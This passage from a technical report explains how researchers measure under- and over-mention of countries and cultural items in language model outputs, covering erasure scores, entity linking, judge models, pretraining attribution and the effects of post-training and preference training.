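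The researchers averaged the probabilities over 955 sentences, because a single sentence could give a fluke result. They used ChatGPT to rephrase "I am from" and checked the output manually, which gave them 16 basic versions, such as "I grew up in" and "My home country is". They then varied the subject, using "she", "they", "my uncle" and so on.

Let *q_i* be country *i*'s share in the reference and *p_i* its share according to the model. The erasure set contains every country that the model under-mentions by more than a chosen factor *r*:

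*S_r* = { *i* : *q_i* / *p_i* > *r* }

"Erasure" here means only this numerical shortfall, without the moral judgement that the word usually carries. The size of the set tells an auditor how many countries fall short. To measure by how much, the researchers defined

ER^*r* = Σ_{*i* in *S_r*} *q_i* log(*q_i* / *p_i*)

The logarithm makes the score depend on relative gaps, so a small country can contribute to it. The weight *q_i* gives the same relative gap more influence where it affects more people.

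If the sum ran over all countries, it would be the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. ER^*r* is the part of that divergence that comes from the erasure set. It becomes the full KL divergence as *r* approaches 0 and every country enters the set, and falls to 0 as *r* grows and the set empties.

The researchers chose *r* = 3 because it was the whole number at which ER^*r* came closest to the KL divergence in all ten of their models. They describe this choice as a mathematical heuristic, and it has no ethical meaning. They mention an alternative based on a US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission guideline, which treats a group's selection rate as substantially different if it is below 80% of another group's. This threshold corresponds to *r* = 1.25 and would put many more countries in the set.

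### The measure on four countries

In the four-country example, the population reference gives India a ratio of 0.677 / 0.20 = 3.39 and Nigeria 0.107 / 0.05 = 2.14. At *r* = 3 only India is in the erasure set, and with natural logarithms

ER^3 = 0.677 × log(3.39) ≈ 0.83

Under equal shares, India's ratio is 1.25 and Nigeria's is 5. Now only Nigeria is in the set, and

ER^3 = 0.25 × log(5) ≈ 0.40

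The KL divergences are 0.67 and 0.26. Both are smaller than ER^3 because they also include Japan and the United States, whose terms are negative.

The threshold matters about as much as the reference. With population shares, lowering *r* to 2 brings Nigeria into the set and raises the score to 0.91. Raising *r* to 3.5 empties the set, so a model that seemed to have a serious problem scores 0.

The ratio also depends on which countries the auditor includes. If the 1,000 mentions came from Hindi prompts and the auditor counted only foreign mentions, India would drop out. Nigeria would then have 33% of the remaining population and 6% of the remaining mentions, a ratio of 5.3. It would enter the erasure set at *r* = 3 even though the model's answers were the same.

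ER^*r* also measures only under-mention. Moving 100 mentions from the United States to Japan would leave both scores unchanged, though Japan would then have half of all mentions. Shares sum to 1, so a shortfall in one country implies an excess elsewhere, but the score doesn't show where. An auditor interested in over-mention has to report the ratios as well.

When an audit counts mentions in generated text, a country can easily get none, even though the model assigns every country at least a tiny probability. This makes *q_i* / *p_i* infinite. The auditor can add a small amount to every count, or use a measure that stays finite, such as the Hellinger affinity. In the example, the affinity is 0.83 against population and 0.95 against equal shares.

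### What the ten models did

GPT-2 gave "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. Across the ten models, 105 of the 127 countries were never in the erasure set at *r* = 3. Of the other 22, five were in it for every model: Eswatini, Madagascar, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda. The amount of erasure varied with the wording of the sentence, but Schwöbel and colleagues found some erasure with every wording. Model size made little difference.

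The composition of the training text seemed to matter much more. GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, had an ER^3 of 0.46 against English-speaking populations, and so did the Pile, the text it was trained on. When the researchers instead used each country's share of the country names in the Pile as the reference, the model's ER^3 fell to 0.08. So the model under-mentions Pakistan relative to the country's population, but hardly at all relative to the training text. The researchers acknowledge that this is a correlation, since they didn't retrain a model on different text to see whether the predictions changed.

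Liu and colleagues object that it is unclear why the probabilities should match this population rather than, say, the countries of the model's users, and whether the score concerns countries or the English speakers in them. The reference is reasonable for "I live in", because if English speakers picked at random finished that sentence truthfully, their answers would follow it. But the same defence doesn't work for "What traditional dances exist?", because nobody would expect truthful answers to that question to follow the number of English speakers in each country.

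The models are also old. They were base models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX and OpenLLaMA families, released between 2019 and 2023 and tested only in English. Later work has moved towards the questions people actually ask, such as where to travel or study, and CROQ covers 24 languages. These later studies mostly use other measures, so there is no series of ER^3 scores to show whether newer models have improved.

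### Training the gap away

Developers can use ER^3 as a training objective because it changes smoothly with a model's parameters almost everywhere. Schwöbel and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 this way, making five passes through their "I live in" sentences and adjusting only the bias terms, a small subset of the parameters. Average ER^3 on held-out sentences fell from 0.61 to 0.007.

The correction also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by about 5%, from 24.7 to 25.9. Setting *r* to 0, which makes the model match the reference for every country instead of correcting only the large gaps, raised perplexity by almost 20%. Adjusting the temperature alone reduced ER^3 only from 0.572 to 0.564, even at the best setting.

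The remedy worked well on new pronouns but less well on new verbs, such as "reside in" when the model had trained on "live in". Since changing the verb weakens the effect, it would be optimistic to expect the same training to change which country's dances a chatbot mentions, and the researchers didn't test anything of that kind. The method also builds the chosen reference distribution into the model. Training on population shares would make the four-country model name India more often, while training on equal shares would mainly raise Nigeria's share of mentions.

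### Counting countries and measuring evenness

Many studies, including CROQ, report how varied the answers are without comparing them with a reference distribution. The simplest measure is the distinct-country count, the number of countries mentioned at least once. It gives a country with one mention the same weight as a country with 400. It also tends to rise with the number of answers, so it is only comparable between samples of the same size. CROQ's other measure, normalised entropy, shows how evenly mentions are spread across countries.

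The four-country model has a country count of 4 and a normalised entropy of 0.87. Both stay the same if we reverse the ranking, so that Japan gets 50 mentions, the United States 200, India 350 and Nigeria 400, because neither measure depends on which country has which share. Measured against population, ER^3 is 0.83 for the original model and 0 for the reversed one. Measured against equal shares, it is 0.40 for both, although the original's erasure set contains Nigeria and the reversed model's contains Japan. A score is therefore hard to interpret without the list of countries it was calculated from.

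Qadri and colleagues found a region that was rarely mentioned but varied when it was. Northern Africa appeared in about eight of their 280 travel answers, and those answers named five different cities. Northern Europe appeared in about 78, and the city was always London. Northern Africa scores higher on both the number of different cities and entropy, but almost no one would be advised to go there.

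The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In CROQ's English test, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B named 109 places and the post-trained version named 174, yet entropy fell from 0.78 to 0.66. This can be partly because entropy is usually normalised by dividing it by the logarithm of the number of places named. A model that named only Japan and the United States, 500 times each, would score 1, the maximum, and rank above the four-country model. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of countries on a fixed list avoids this. With a list of four, the two-country model scores 0.5.

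Entropy isn't free of a reference anyway. If *u* stands for equal shares among *n* places, normalised entropy equals

1 − KL(*p* ‖ *u*) / log *n*

where KL(*p* ‖ *u*) is the KL divergence of the model's shares from equal shares. An auditor who treats higher entropy as fairer has therefore chosen equal shares, perhaps without noticing.

Ratios can have a hidden reference too. In their work on fame, Macedo and colleagues divide the observed number of Wikipedia page views by the number expected from a person's overall popularity and the size of each language edition. Applied to mentions, with *n_il* for the mentions of country *i* in language *l*, the ratio is

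*R_il* = (*n_il* / *n_l*) / (*n_i* / *n*)

where *n_l* is the total for the language, *n_i* the total for the country and *n* the total of all mentions. This is a good way to find countries that stand out in one language, such as Russia in Azerbaijani. But the reference is the model's own average across languages. If Japan took 40% of the mentions in every language, its ratio would be 1 in all of them.

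## Detecting countries and cultural items in generated text

Every share or ratio in an audit starts from a count, which depends on how a program identifies the countries a text is about. Suppose a model writes, "Leila came home late, reheated her aunt's makloube and finished the baklava." Makloube is a Levantine dish of rice, vegetables and meat. A reader who knows the food would guess that Leila's family comes from the eastern Mediterranean, but a program may detect one country, several or none.

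### One dinner, four methods

The simplest program searches the text for names on a list of countries. It finds none in Leila's dinner. This method takes little compute, is easy to repeat, and works well on answers that name the country, such as "In Peru, people dance the marinera". The list needs variants like "UK" and "Britain", adjectives like "Peruvian", and the different endings that a country's name takes in languages such as Russian. The program can also produce false hits. If it ignores capital letters, it counts both "Jordan" and "turkey" as countries in "Jordan carved the turkey".

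Entity linking looks for cultural items instead. *MAKIEVAL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) automates this. GPT-4o-mini first picks out the food in the text, here makloube and baklava. A program then looks up each name in Wikidata, a free database run by volunteers. Each item in Wikidata has one identifier and labels in many languages, and the program searches the labels in the prompt's language first, then those in English. Several entries can share a label ("lemon" is a fruit and a film), so the program follows each candidate's links up to broader classes and keeps a candidate that leads to a suitable one, such as food. Finally, it reads the country of origin from the entry, so Leila's dinner counts towards whichever countries the entries for makloube and baklava list.

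A second language model can also act as a judge and read the whole answer, as in CROQ. The result depends on the judge's instructions. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues tried one prompt that asked only for places the text mentions, one that allowed the judge to infer places, and one in between. They chose the middle one and describe it as allowing limited inference, although its wording forbids inferring countries from general knowledge. A judge that followed it strictly would find no country in Leila's dinner, while one allowed to infer might answer Syria, Lebanon or Jordan.

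The fourth method is to read probabilities directly, as Schwöbel and colleagues did with country names. An auditor would stop the sentence at "reheated her aunt's" and compare "makloube", "lasagna" and other dishes as continuations. This requires access to the model's probabilities, so researchers mostly use it on open models. Naous, Savit and colleagues (2025), in *Camellia*, applied it to nine Asian languages, with sentences from social media in which they left a gap for a dish, a name or a place. If *a_1* to *a_N* are Asian items, *b_1* to *b_M* Western ones and *c* is the sentence, their Cultural Bias Score is

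(1 / *NM*) Σ_i Σ_j 1[*P*(*b_j* | *c*) > *P*(*a_i* | *c*)]

where the bracket counts 1 if the Western item is more probable and 0 otherwise. The score is therefore the percentage of pairs that the Western item wins.

In sentences that only an Asian item fits, such as one about what to drink on a trip to Korea, the score should be close to zero. For the four models in the study, it was mostly between 30% and 40%, which is a clear failure. The score was only slightly higher in sentences that any item fits, such as "I'm definitely eating ___ today". This result is harder to interpret, because a score below 50% in a neutral sentence means that the Asian item is more probable in most pairs. The score also can't be converted into shares of mentions, because it counts a dish that is a hundred times as probable as its rival the same as one that is barely ahead.

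### An early pipeline from prompts to countries

Faisal and Anastasopoulos (2023) used entity linking on a large scale in *Geographic and Geopolitical Biases of Language Models*. They applied it to text generated by GPT-2 and BLOOM-560m, small base models from 2019 and 2022 that are long obsolete.

The researchers collected news sentences about each of 67 countries and found the units inside a model that responded most strongly to each country. While the model wrote, they held one country's units at the values typical of text about that country. The prompt also named a country, which could be a different one, so a model might continue "In USA" with its China units active. They combined each country's units with each prompt country and five templates, and generated five sentences per combination, for a total of 112,225 sentences for each model and news collection. A program then linked the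 items in the sentences to Wikidata and from there to countries.

In all eight languages tested, the ten most-named countries had a larger share of the items in the generated text than in the news. The United States alone accounted for about 11.5% of the generated items. Each of the 67 countries appeared in the same number of prompts, so the American share would have been about 1.5% if the items had followed the prompts. Japan ranked seventh in BLOOM's text and ninth in GPT-2's.

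The news is a useful comparison despite Wikidata's lean towards Western countries, which Faisal and Anastasopoulos concede. The same program processed the news and the generated text, so much of that lean should cancel out when the two are compared. The 11.5% has no such comparison, so the lean still affects it. The news collections also had about 100 sentences for each country, so their coverage was probably more even than an ordinary newspaper's. Since every prompt named a country, the study measures how far a model drifts from the place it should be writing about, not which country it would pick for a location-neutral question.

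### Four measures of cultural awareness

MAKIEVAL's basic prompt does not specify a place: "Write a short text (around 50 words) about a person having dinner." Other versions add the person's country or a name common there. Zhao and colleagues wrote such prompts for food, drinks, clothing, books, music and transport, in 13 languages and covering 19 countries and regions. Seven models, including GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of Llama 3, answered each of the 1,716 prompts 500 times. That makes about six million texts, although the paper gives the total as 85.8 million.

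The framework computes four measures from the linked items:

- Granularity is the share of items that are specific. "Spaghetti" scores 1 and "pasta dishes" scores 0, so a text that mentions makloube and "a dessert" scores 0.5.
- Diversity is the number of different items in a model's answers to a prompt. If baklava comes up in 300 answers, it still counts once.
- Cultural specificity is the share of items that belong to the country in question. If the prompt asks about a person from Turkey and three of the four dishes are Turkish, the score is 0.75.
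- Consensus is the overlap between two languages for the same prompt, |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|, where *A* and *B* are the sets of items. If the Arabic answers contain makloube, hummus and baklava, and the English ones hummus, baklava and pizza, two of four items are shared and the score is 0.5.

None of these is a measure of over-mention, but the neutral prompts come close. The smaller Llama model, which the paper uses as its example, mostly mentioned items from the country of the prompt's language, such as Turkish items in Turkish. The other items came especially from China, Italy and the United States. This resembles the effect of the question's language in CROQ, though the foreign countries differ.

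Diversity was slightly higher when the prompt was in the language of the country it named, at 26.5 items compared with 23.6 in other languages, but there were many exceptions. Diversity was lowest for books. When asked in English about an American reader, one model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* in 499 of 500 answers. Granularity depended on the model and the language, but hardly on the country. Chinese answers were more specific than English or Turkish ones, which may reflect Chinese vocabulary rather than culture.

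Naming the country usually raised specificity, with the largest gains for English prompts. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of English in training data. Part of the difference may arise because Turkish prompts already bring up Turkish food when no country is named, which leaves less room for a gain.

Consensus was low everywhere, at about 0.20 for GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek and the larger Llama, and 0.11 for Mistral's model. On food, GPT-4o-mini's answers overlapped more between European languages, and between Japanese and Korean. A low score can mean that a model describes Turkish life differently in Hindi and in German, but the score would also fall if the program failed to detect the same dish in one of the two languages.

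### Missing and shared items

The share of items with no match in Wikidata ranged from 26% for transport to 36% for clothing. Zhao and colleagues checked the unmatched items and found many books, songs and dishes that don't exist. Dropping these makes sense when measuring cultural knowledge, but less clearly when counting mentions, because an invented "traditional Ghanaian stew" still mentions Ghana.

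Other items have no entry, or no label in the right language. When Naous and colleagues searched Wikidata for Indian dishes, they found 253 with a Hindi name and 24 with a Malayalam one. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, report that an earlier benchmark took 11,436 Western places from Wikidata but only 1,061 Arab ones. Using OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers edit, they raised the number of Arab places to 23,765.

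Missing entries distort an audit because they affect some countries more than others. Suppose a model mentions 100 Italian and 100 Ghanaian dishes, and the database has entries for 95 of the Italian ones and 50 of the Ghanaian ones. The audit will attribute 66% of the mentions it detects to Italy, and the whole gap between the two countries will come from the database.

Some dishes belong to several countries. Turks, Greeks and Syrians all make baklava, so an auditor can assign each mention to a single country of origin, such as Turkey, split it equally among the three, or count it once for each. If a model mentions baklava 100 times, Greece gets 0, 33 or 100 mentions under these rules. Counting each mention once for every country also raises the total, which lowers the share of countries whose dishes aren't shared.

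Counting an item towards its country of origin can mislead even when the origin is undisputed. A text about a student in Seoul who orders pizza counts towards Italy, although nothing in it happens there. Some of Italy's prominence in responses to the neutral prompts may come from food that people eat almost everywhere.

### Words with several senses

In Arabic, the word for makloube is also the ordinary adjective "flipped". Naous and Xu give an example in which a model finds the dish in an English text but misses it in the same text in Arabic. The word for lasagna doesn't have this ambiguity, because the Arabic spelling of a foreign word usually has no other meaning.

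The CAMeL-2 dataset was built to test this at scale. It contains 58,086 Arab and Western items in Arabic and English, and 367 sentences and short texts to put them in. In one task, models had to extract the item from a text. The table shows how often Llama 3.3 70B succeeded.

| Type of item | Arabic text: Arab items | Arabic text: Western items | English text: Arab items | English text: Western items |
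|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7% | 95.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Women's names | 63.4% | 77.4% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Sports clubs | 68.6% | 79.0% | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| Food | 84.1% | 84.7% | 95.8% | 98.2% |
| Authors | 92.6% | 90.3% | 99.0% | 99.2% |

The gaps nearly vanish in English, so a lack of knowledge about Arab places can't fully explain them. The evidence that names' other meanings contribute to the gaps is strongest among common place names. Models with about 70 billion parameters found roughly 70% of the Arab places whose names have other meanings and close to 90% of those whose names don't. Accuracy also fell for items that appear more than a million times in Arabic web text, many of which are everyday words. Overlap with words in other languages that use Arabic script adds to the confusion. For example, the name of the Moroccan town of Ouazzane is the Persian word for "weight".

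An auditor who used this model to find places in Arabic answers would undercount Arab ones. If the answers contained equal numbers of Arab and Western places and the model found them at the rates in the table, the measured Arab share would be 46%. This error is small compared with the differences in CROQ, but it would be much larger for some countries, because accuracy fell to 40–60% where most place names are also ordinary words.

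The error doesn't always favour Western items. In a similar test, Naous and colleagues found that models usually extracted Asian items more accurately than Western ones from texts in Asian languages. Vietnamese and Urdu were exceptions for Llama and Qwen. An auditor therefore has to measure the error in each language rather than apply one correction to all of them.

### Names in several pieces

A rare name is usually split into several tokens, which helps some methods and hurts others. Splitting seems to help when a model has to find a name in a text. In CAMeL-2, models did worst on Arab place names that were a single token, especially when that token was also an ordinary word. In that case, the model receives the same input token for the town and the everyday word.

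When an auditor measures the probability a model assigns to a country name, each extra token multiplies the result by another number below 1, so names with several tokens tend to score lower, as Schwöbel and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose "lasagna" is one token with a probability of 1%, while "makloube" is split into "mak", "lou" and "be", with probabilities of 2%, 60% and 70%. The product is 0.84%, so "makloube" scores lower than "lasagna", even though "mak" was twice as likely as "lasagna" to come first.

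The product of the token probabilities is the probability that the model writes exactly "makloube". It can underestimate the probability that the model names the dish, because the model may also spell it "maklouba" or "makloubeh". An auditor can add the probabilities of these spellings together, but a dish whose name comes from a language with another script can have many more spellings than a country has names.

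### What a judge's accuracy leaves open

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues checked CROQ's judge by hand on 264 answers, one for each of the 66 subtopics in four languages. With the prompt they chose, the judge identified the country correctly in all but four answers (98%). The other two prompts reached 91% and 94% on the same answers, so rewording the prompt can change accuracy by more than the chosen prompt's remaining error rate.

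The four languages were English, Spanish, Catalan and Basque, so the check can't show how well the judge reads Amharic, Assamese or Hausa. All four use the Latin alphabet, and three are official in parts of Spain. The results hint that smaller languages are harder for the judge. When the researchers also required the right region within a country, accuracy was 97% in Spanish and Catalan but 86% in Basque.

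Sixty-six answers per language are also too few to show whether the errors favour particular countries, because most countries will appear in few or none of them. The researchers used the same answers to choose the best prompt, which makes its score slightly optimistic.

MAKIEVAL's check covers more varied scripts. Native speakers reviewed what GPT-4o-mini extracted from 300 texts in each of English, Chinese, Arabic and Hindi. GPT-4o-mini found 97% to nearly 100% of the relevant items, but 9% to 14% of what it extracted was wrong. In texts about food it often listed cutlery, which the Wikidata step can filter out. Zhao and colleagues also planned to include Hausa and Yoruba, but dropped them because the open models wrote incoherent text in both.

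Extraction can also fail because a model answers in the wrong language. BLOOM wrote about 6% of its sentences in a different language from the prompt, and in MAKIEVAL's pilot runs Qwen answered in Chinese up to 80% of the time. A program that searches a Chinese answer for Turkish dish names will find nothing. Zhao and colleagues solved this by telling Qwen and Mistral which language to use.

### Answers that drop out of the count

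The Hausa answers in CROQ without an identifiable country, nearly a third of the total, may include refusals, abstract answers, garbled text and places the judge missed. The published count doesn't separate these.

How an auditor treats answers with no identifiable country changes the comparison between languages and between models. Hausa has 51 own-country mentions per 100 questions and Swahili has 78. Counting only answers with an identifiable country removes most of the difference, with 74 per 100 for Hausa and 79 for Swahili. Among the models, Command R had by far the most answers without a country, 4,815 out of 31,680, compared with 877 for DeepSeek. Leaving them out raises Command R's own-country figure from 43 to 51.

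Both calculations are legitimate. The first describes what users receive, including answers that name no place, while the second describes which places come up when any do. But an audit that drops the answers without places and doesn't report them can make a model seem to work as well in Hausa as in Swahili, even if it often fails in Hausa.

### Forcing a choice of place

The number of empty answers also depends on the prompt. CROQ tells the model to choose a place, while MAKIEVAL's neutral prompt lets it describe a dinner that could happen anywhere. The two are related by a simple identity:

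*P*(Japan) = *P*(any place) × *P*(Japan | any place)

A forced prompt pushes the first factor on the right close to 1, so the result is mostly an estimate of the second. It can support a claim such as "when this model has to pick a country, it picks Japan more often than India", but not a claim about how often ordinary users read about Japan. In CROQ, Japan comes up in roughly a quarter of the English answers. If models named a place in 40% of ordinary answers and chose among countries in the same way, the figure would be about 10%.

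Models may choose places differently when they are told to pick one, though. The instruction could lead them to give a more striking example than they otherwise would. Without it, they may also name places often for some topics, such as dances, and rarely for others, such as the role of neighbours, which would change the mix of countries.

A free prompt measures the left side of the identity directly, which is what matters for users if the prompts resemble theirs. However, a low count is ambiguous. If Ghana hardly ever appears, the model may name other countries instead, or it may rarely name any country. To tell these apart, the auditor has to report how many answers mention a place, and that number depends on the extraction method. For example, a program that matches country names finds no place in the passage about Leila's dinner, while a program that links dishes to places finds at least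 one.

The prompts may explain part of the disagreement about Japan, which ranks first or nearly first among the foreign countries mentioned in CROQ but isn't among the countries that stood out in the smaller Llama's free answers. The models, topics and extraction methods also differ, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the prompts. A direct test would ask the same models the same questions with and without the instruction to choose, and count the answers the same way.

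## How training makes a few countries stand out

A model may keep naming Japan because its training text discusses Japan a lot, because post-training made familiar answers more likely, or because a pattern learned in one language carries over to the others. All three could be true at once, but each needs a different remedy. For example, adding web pages about Ghana to the training data won't help much if fine-tuning then narrows the answers again.

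### Tracing dishes and clothes to the training text

The simplest explanation for why a few countries stand out is that they appear more often in the training text. Schwöbel and colleagues found that GPT-NeoX's probabilities for country names were close to the countries' shares of its training text. They didn't study which dishes or clothes a model associates with each country.

*Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (Li, Goel and colleagues, 2024) traces what OLMo-7B, a small base model, writes about different cultures to its pretraining text, which is public and searchable. The method, MEMOED, starts with sentences for the model to continue, such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". Li, Goel and colleagues sampled 300 continuations about food and 300 about clothing for each of 110 cultures. A Llama model then extracted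 2,370 different foods and 1,002 different garments from the continuations.

Next, the researchers searched the training text for documents that contain both an item and the name of a culture. To judge whether a document is really about that culture, they calculated

log₂ ( *n_C* / (*n_other* + ε) )

where *n_C* is the number of times the document names the culture, *n_other* is the number of times it names any other culture, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A document counts as evidence in two cases:

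- The score is at least 0, so the document names the culture at least as often as all others combined. The item must also appear within 2,048 tokens of the culture's name, which is the longest stretch the model processes at once in training.
- The score is between −1 and 0, so the document names the culture at least half as often as all others combined. The item must then appear within two sentences of the name.

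A page about a Japanese wedding that mentions a kimono would count as evidence for Japan. A list of 50 national costumes wouldn't count, even if "Japan" and "kimono" appeared side by side, because it also names many other countries.

In the last step, the researchers compare cultures. For each one, they divide the number of evidence documents by the total number of documents that contain the item. If Japan's result for "kimono" is at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average for the cultures whose continuations included a kimono, they classify the kimono as memorised for Japan. When an item came up for five cultures or fewer, they pick the culture with the highest result, provided that result exceeds 1/110.

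This gives four kinds of association. The last two columns show how much of the model's output each kind accounts for, averaged over the cultures.

| Association | What it means | Example | Food | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | The training text ties the item to this culture | Kimono for Japan | 4% | 0.8% |
| Diffuse | The model produces the item for at least half of the cultures | Rice, T-shirt | 79% | 91% |
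| Cross-culture | The item is memorised for one culture but appears for another | Kimono for South Korea | 11% | 4% |
| Weak | The item is a broader version of one the model knows | Robe, from kimono | 5% | 3% |

The model usually describes its imaginary neighbours as eating rice and wearing T-shirts, wherever they come from. Word frequency in the training text can explain this too. Nearly all the diffuse garments appear there at least 1,000 times as often as the memorised ones.

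The averages hide large differences between cultures. Memorised dishes make up 42% of the food output for Mexico and none for Trinidad and Tobago. For clothing, only 45 of the 110 cultures have any memorised items. Cultures mentioned in more documents tend to have more memorised items (Spearman correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing).

### Kimonos in South Korea

The model also assigns items from frequently discussed cultures to other cultures. The more documents the training text has about a culture's clothing, the more often the garments memorised for that culture appear in outputs about others, with a correlation of 0.763. For food, the correlation is 0.716. When the model described neighbours of different nationalities, it mentioned kimonos most often for Japanese neighbours, followed by South Korean ones, and sometimes for Italian, Kenyan and Salvadoran ones.

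Li and colleagues suggest that this happens when documents discuss two cultures together. Documents that mention Japan, South Korea and kimonos are largely about fashion, art and Asian culture, so the model may have learned to treat the kimono as generally Asian. The researchers examined only four items this way, and the topics of the documents can't establish the cause.

Some of what the method counts as spillover is accurate. It classifies biryani as memorised for India and the hijab as memorised for Iran, so it counts biryani for Pakistan and the hijab for Saudi Arabia as cross-culture, even though Pakistanis eat biryani and many Saudi women wear the hijab. When several cultures share an item, the one with the most documents tends to get the highest score, and the item then counts as spillover for all the others. This probably inflates the two correlations, but it can't explain outputs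 such as a Kenyan wearing a kimono.

The results suggest how a much-discussed country could displace others in OLMo-7B's outputs. If the model has learned the names of many Japanese garments and few Ghanaian ones, it has more ways to give an answer about Japan. But every prompt in the study names a culture, so the results don't show which country the model would pick if the prompt named none.

But the amount of text in a country's language is a poor guide to how often models name the country. CROQ's count for Russia is low, even though there is a lot of text in Russian. How often the text discusses a country's dances, food and manners might be a better guide, but Fernandez de Landa and colleagues didn't count that.

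### Before and after post-training

If chatbots favoured Japan only because of their pretraining text, base models should favour it just as much. To test this, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues asked the base and final versions of eight open models the 1,320 CROQ questions, in English only. The table shows the results, with the base model first in each cell. The last column is a recalculation, explained below.

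| Model | Japan | United States | China | Countries named | Normalised entropy | Entropy before normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 164 → 407 | 144 → 391 | 85 → 25 | 109 → 174 | 0.78 → 0.66 | 3.66 → 3.40 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 237 → 417 | 194 → 333 | 116 → 35 | 117 → 174 | 0.79 → 0.65 | 3.76 → 3.35 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 124 → 269 | 317 → 217 | 80 → 18 | 95 → 136 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 3.19 → 3.49 |
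| Gemma-2-27B | 100 → 250 | 202 → 285 | 71 → 23 | 80 → 154 | 0.77 → 0.73 | 3.37 → 3.68 |
| Mistral-7B | 98 → 233 | 146 → 580 | 73 → 34 | 91 → 160 | 0.81 → 0.63 | 3.65 → 3.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98 → 321 | 385 → 304 | 32 → 310 | 147 → 150 | 0.71 → 0.62 | 3.54 → 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 183 → 489 | 399 → 247 | 35 → 140 | 142 → 118 | 0.65 → 0.61 | 3.22 → 2.91 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 180 → 343 | 606 → 386 | 67 → 192 | 144 → 127 | 0.66 → 0.60 | 3.28 → 2.91 |

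After post-training, mentions of Japan rise in all eight models, while mentions of the United States rise in four and fall in the other four, including all three Qwen models. The Qwen results do not match the researchers' statement that post-training increases mentions of both countries in every model family.

Part of the rise for Japan comes from the final models naming a usable place more often. The base models failed to name one for an average of 243 questions, and the final models for 13. Among answers that do name a place, post-training nearly doubled mentions of Japan, from 14 to 26 per 100, while mentions of the United States changed little, from 28 to 26.

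After post-training, China's numbers fall in the five models from Meta, Google and Mistral and rise in all three from Alibaba, nearly tenfold in the smallest. This is hard to reconcile with Fernandez de Landa and colleagues' conclusion that post-training makes models more alike whatever their origin. The effect seems to depend on what each developer puts into its post-training data.

### Whether the answers become narrower

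The paper also reports that entropy falls after post-training for all models, but in its own figures, Gemma-2-9B's normalised entropy rises from 0.70 to 0.71.

The larger problem is how the paper normalises its scores. It gives no formula, but its description suggests the usual division by the logarithm of the number of countries named, which differs between the two versions of a model. Multiplying the scores by that logarithm reverses the division and gives the last column of the table. On this measure, variety increases from the base to the final version in both Gemma models and decreases in the other six. The final Gemma-2-27B is about as varied as a model that mentions 40 countries equally often, compared with 29 for its base version.

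Six of the eight models also name more countries after post-training than before, but most of them devote a larger share of their answers to the countries they name most often.

The base and final models also received different prompts. The researchers gave the base models four sample questions with answers, and two of the answers began with "I'll choose" followed by a country. If a model then repeated one of the sample countries, the researchers counted its answer as missing. The samples may have affected which countries the base models chose, and excluding the repeats certainly removed some mentions of the sample countries.

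As a check, the researchers gave three final OLMo models the same prompt as the base models. The United States and Japan still often ranked highest, so the prompt can't explain the whole pattern, but it could explain part of the change. Because of this problem, *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) leaves out base models when it compares how much models repeat themselves at successive stages of training.

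### Which stage of post-training matters

The OLMo developers also release versions from between supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and most of the change has already happened by then. In OLMo-3-7B, mentions of Japan rise from 35 in the base model to 395 after supervised fine-tuning and 478 in the final version. The base model gave no usable place for 608 questions, but mentions of Japan per 100 answers with a place still rise from 5 to 32 after supervised fine-tuning.

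Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always favour Japan. In OLMo-2-7B, it raises mentions of the United States from 97 to 520, but mentions of Japan only from 64 to 130. In the larger OLMo-2-32B, the two countries are almost level after this stage, at 390 and 361 mentions.

The step from base model to fine-tuned model is harder to interpret because the prompt also changes. The later step, from the fine-tuned to the final model, doesn't have this problem if both used the ordinary chat format. In this later step, mentions of Japan rise in two of the four OLMo models and fall in the other two, while normalised entropy rises in three. Preference training and the reinforcement learning after it therefore don't consistently narrow the choice of countries in these models.

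*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can make a model's answers too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data. It can also bring variety closer to a chosen target, whether the answers start out too uniform or too varied. If that holds for the countries a model mentions, fine-tuning could correct over-mention as well as cause it.

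### Raters who prefer the familiar

Preference training could still narrow a model's answers to any single question. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this happens because people prefer typical text. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like what they have seen before and to trust what is easy to read. If raters do the same when they compare replies, they will reward a conventional reply over an equally good but unusual one.

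To test this, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies for both correctness and helpfulness. The two replies in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The researchers modelled the helpfulness rating as

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *r*_true(*x*, *y*) + α log *π*_ref(*y* | *x*) + ε(*x*)

where *r*_true is the real usefulness of reply *y* to prompt *x*, *π*_ref is the probability that a base model gives to the reply, and ε is noise. A positive α means that raters give extra credit for typical text. The estimates were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

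In standard preference training, developers maximise the reward while penalising the model for moving away from its base version. If β is the strength of this penalty, the best possible model satisfies

*π*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *π*_ref(*y* | *x*)^γ exp(*r*_true(*x*, *y*) / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

When several replies are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power γ changes their relative probabilities. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which widens the gaps between likely and unlikely replies. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. In the report's opening example of five countries' dances, Spain had a probability of 30% and Peru 10%. If α equals β, then γ is 2, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.5, and Spain's probability rises to 40% while Peru's falls to 4%. Training builds this change into the model, so it affects users even if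 they leave the temperature at 1.

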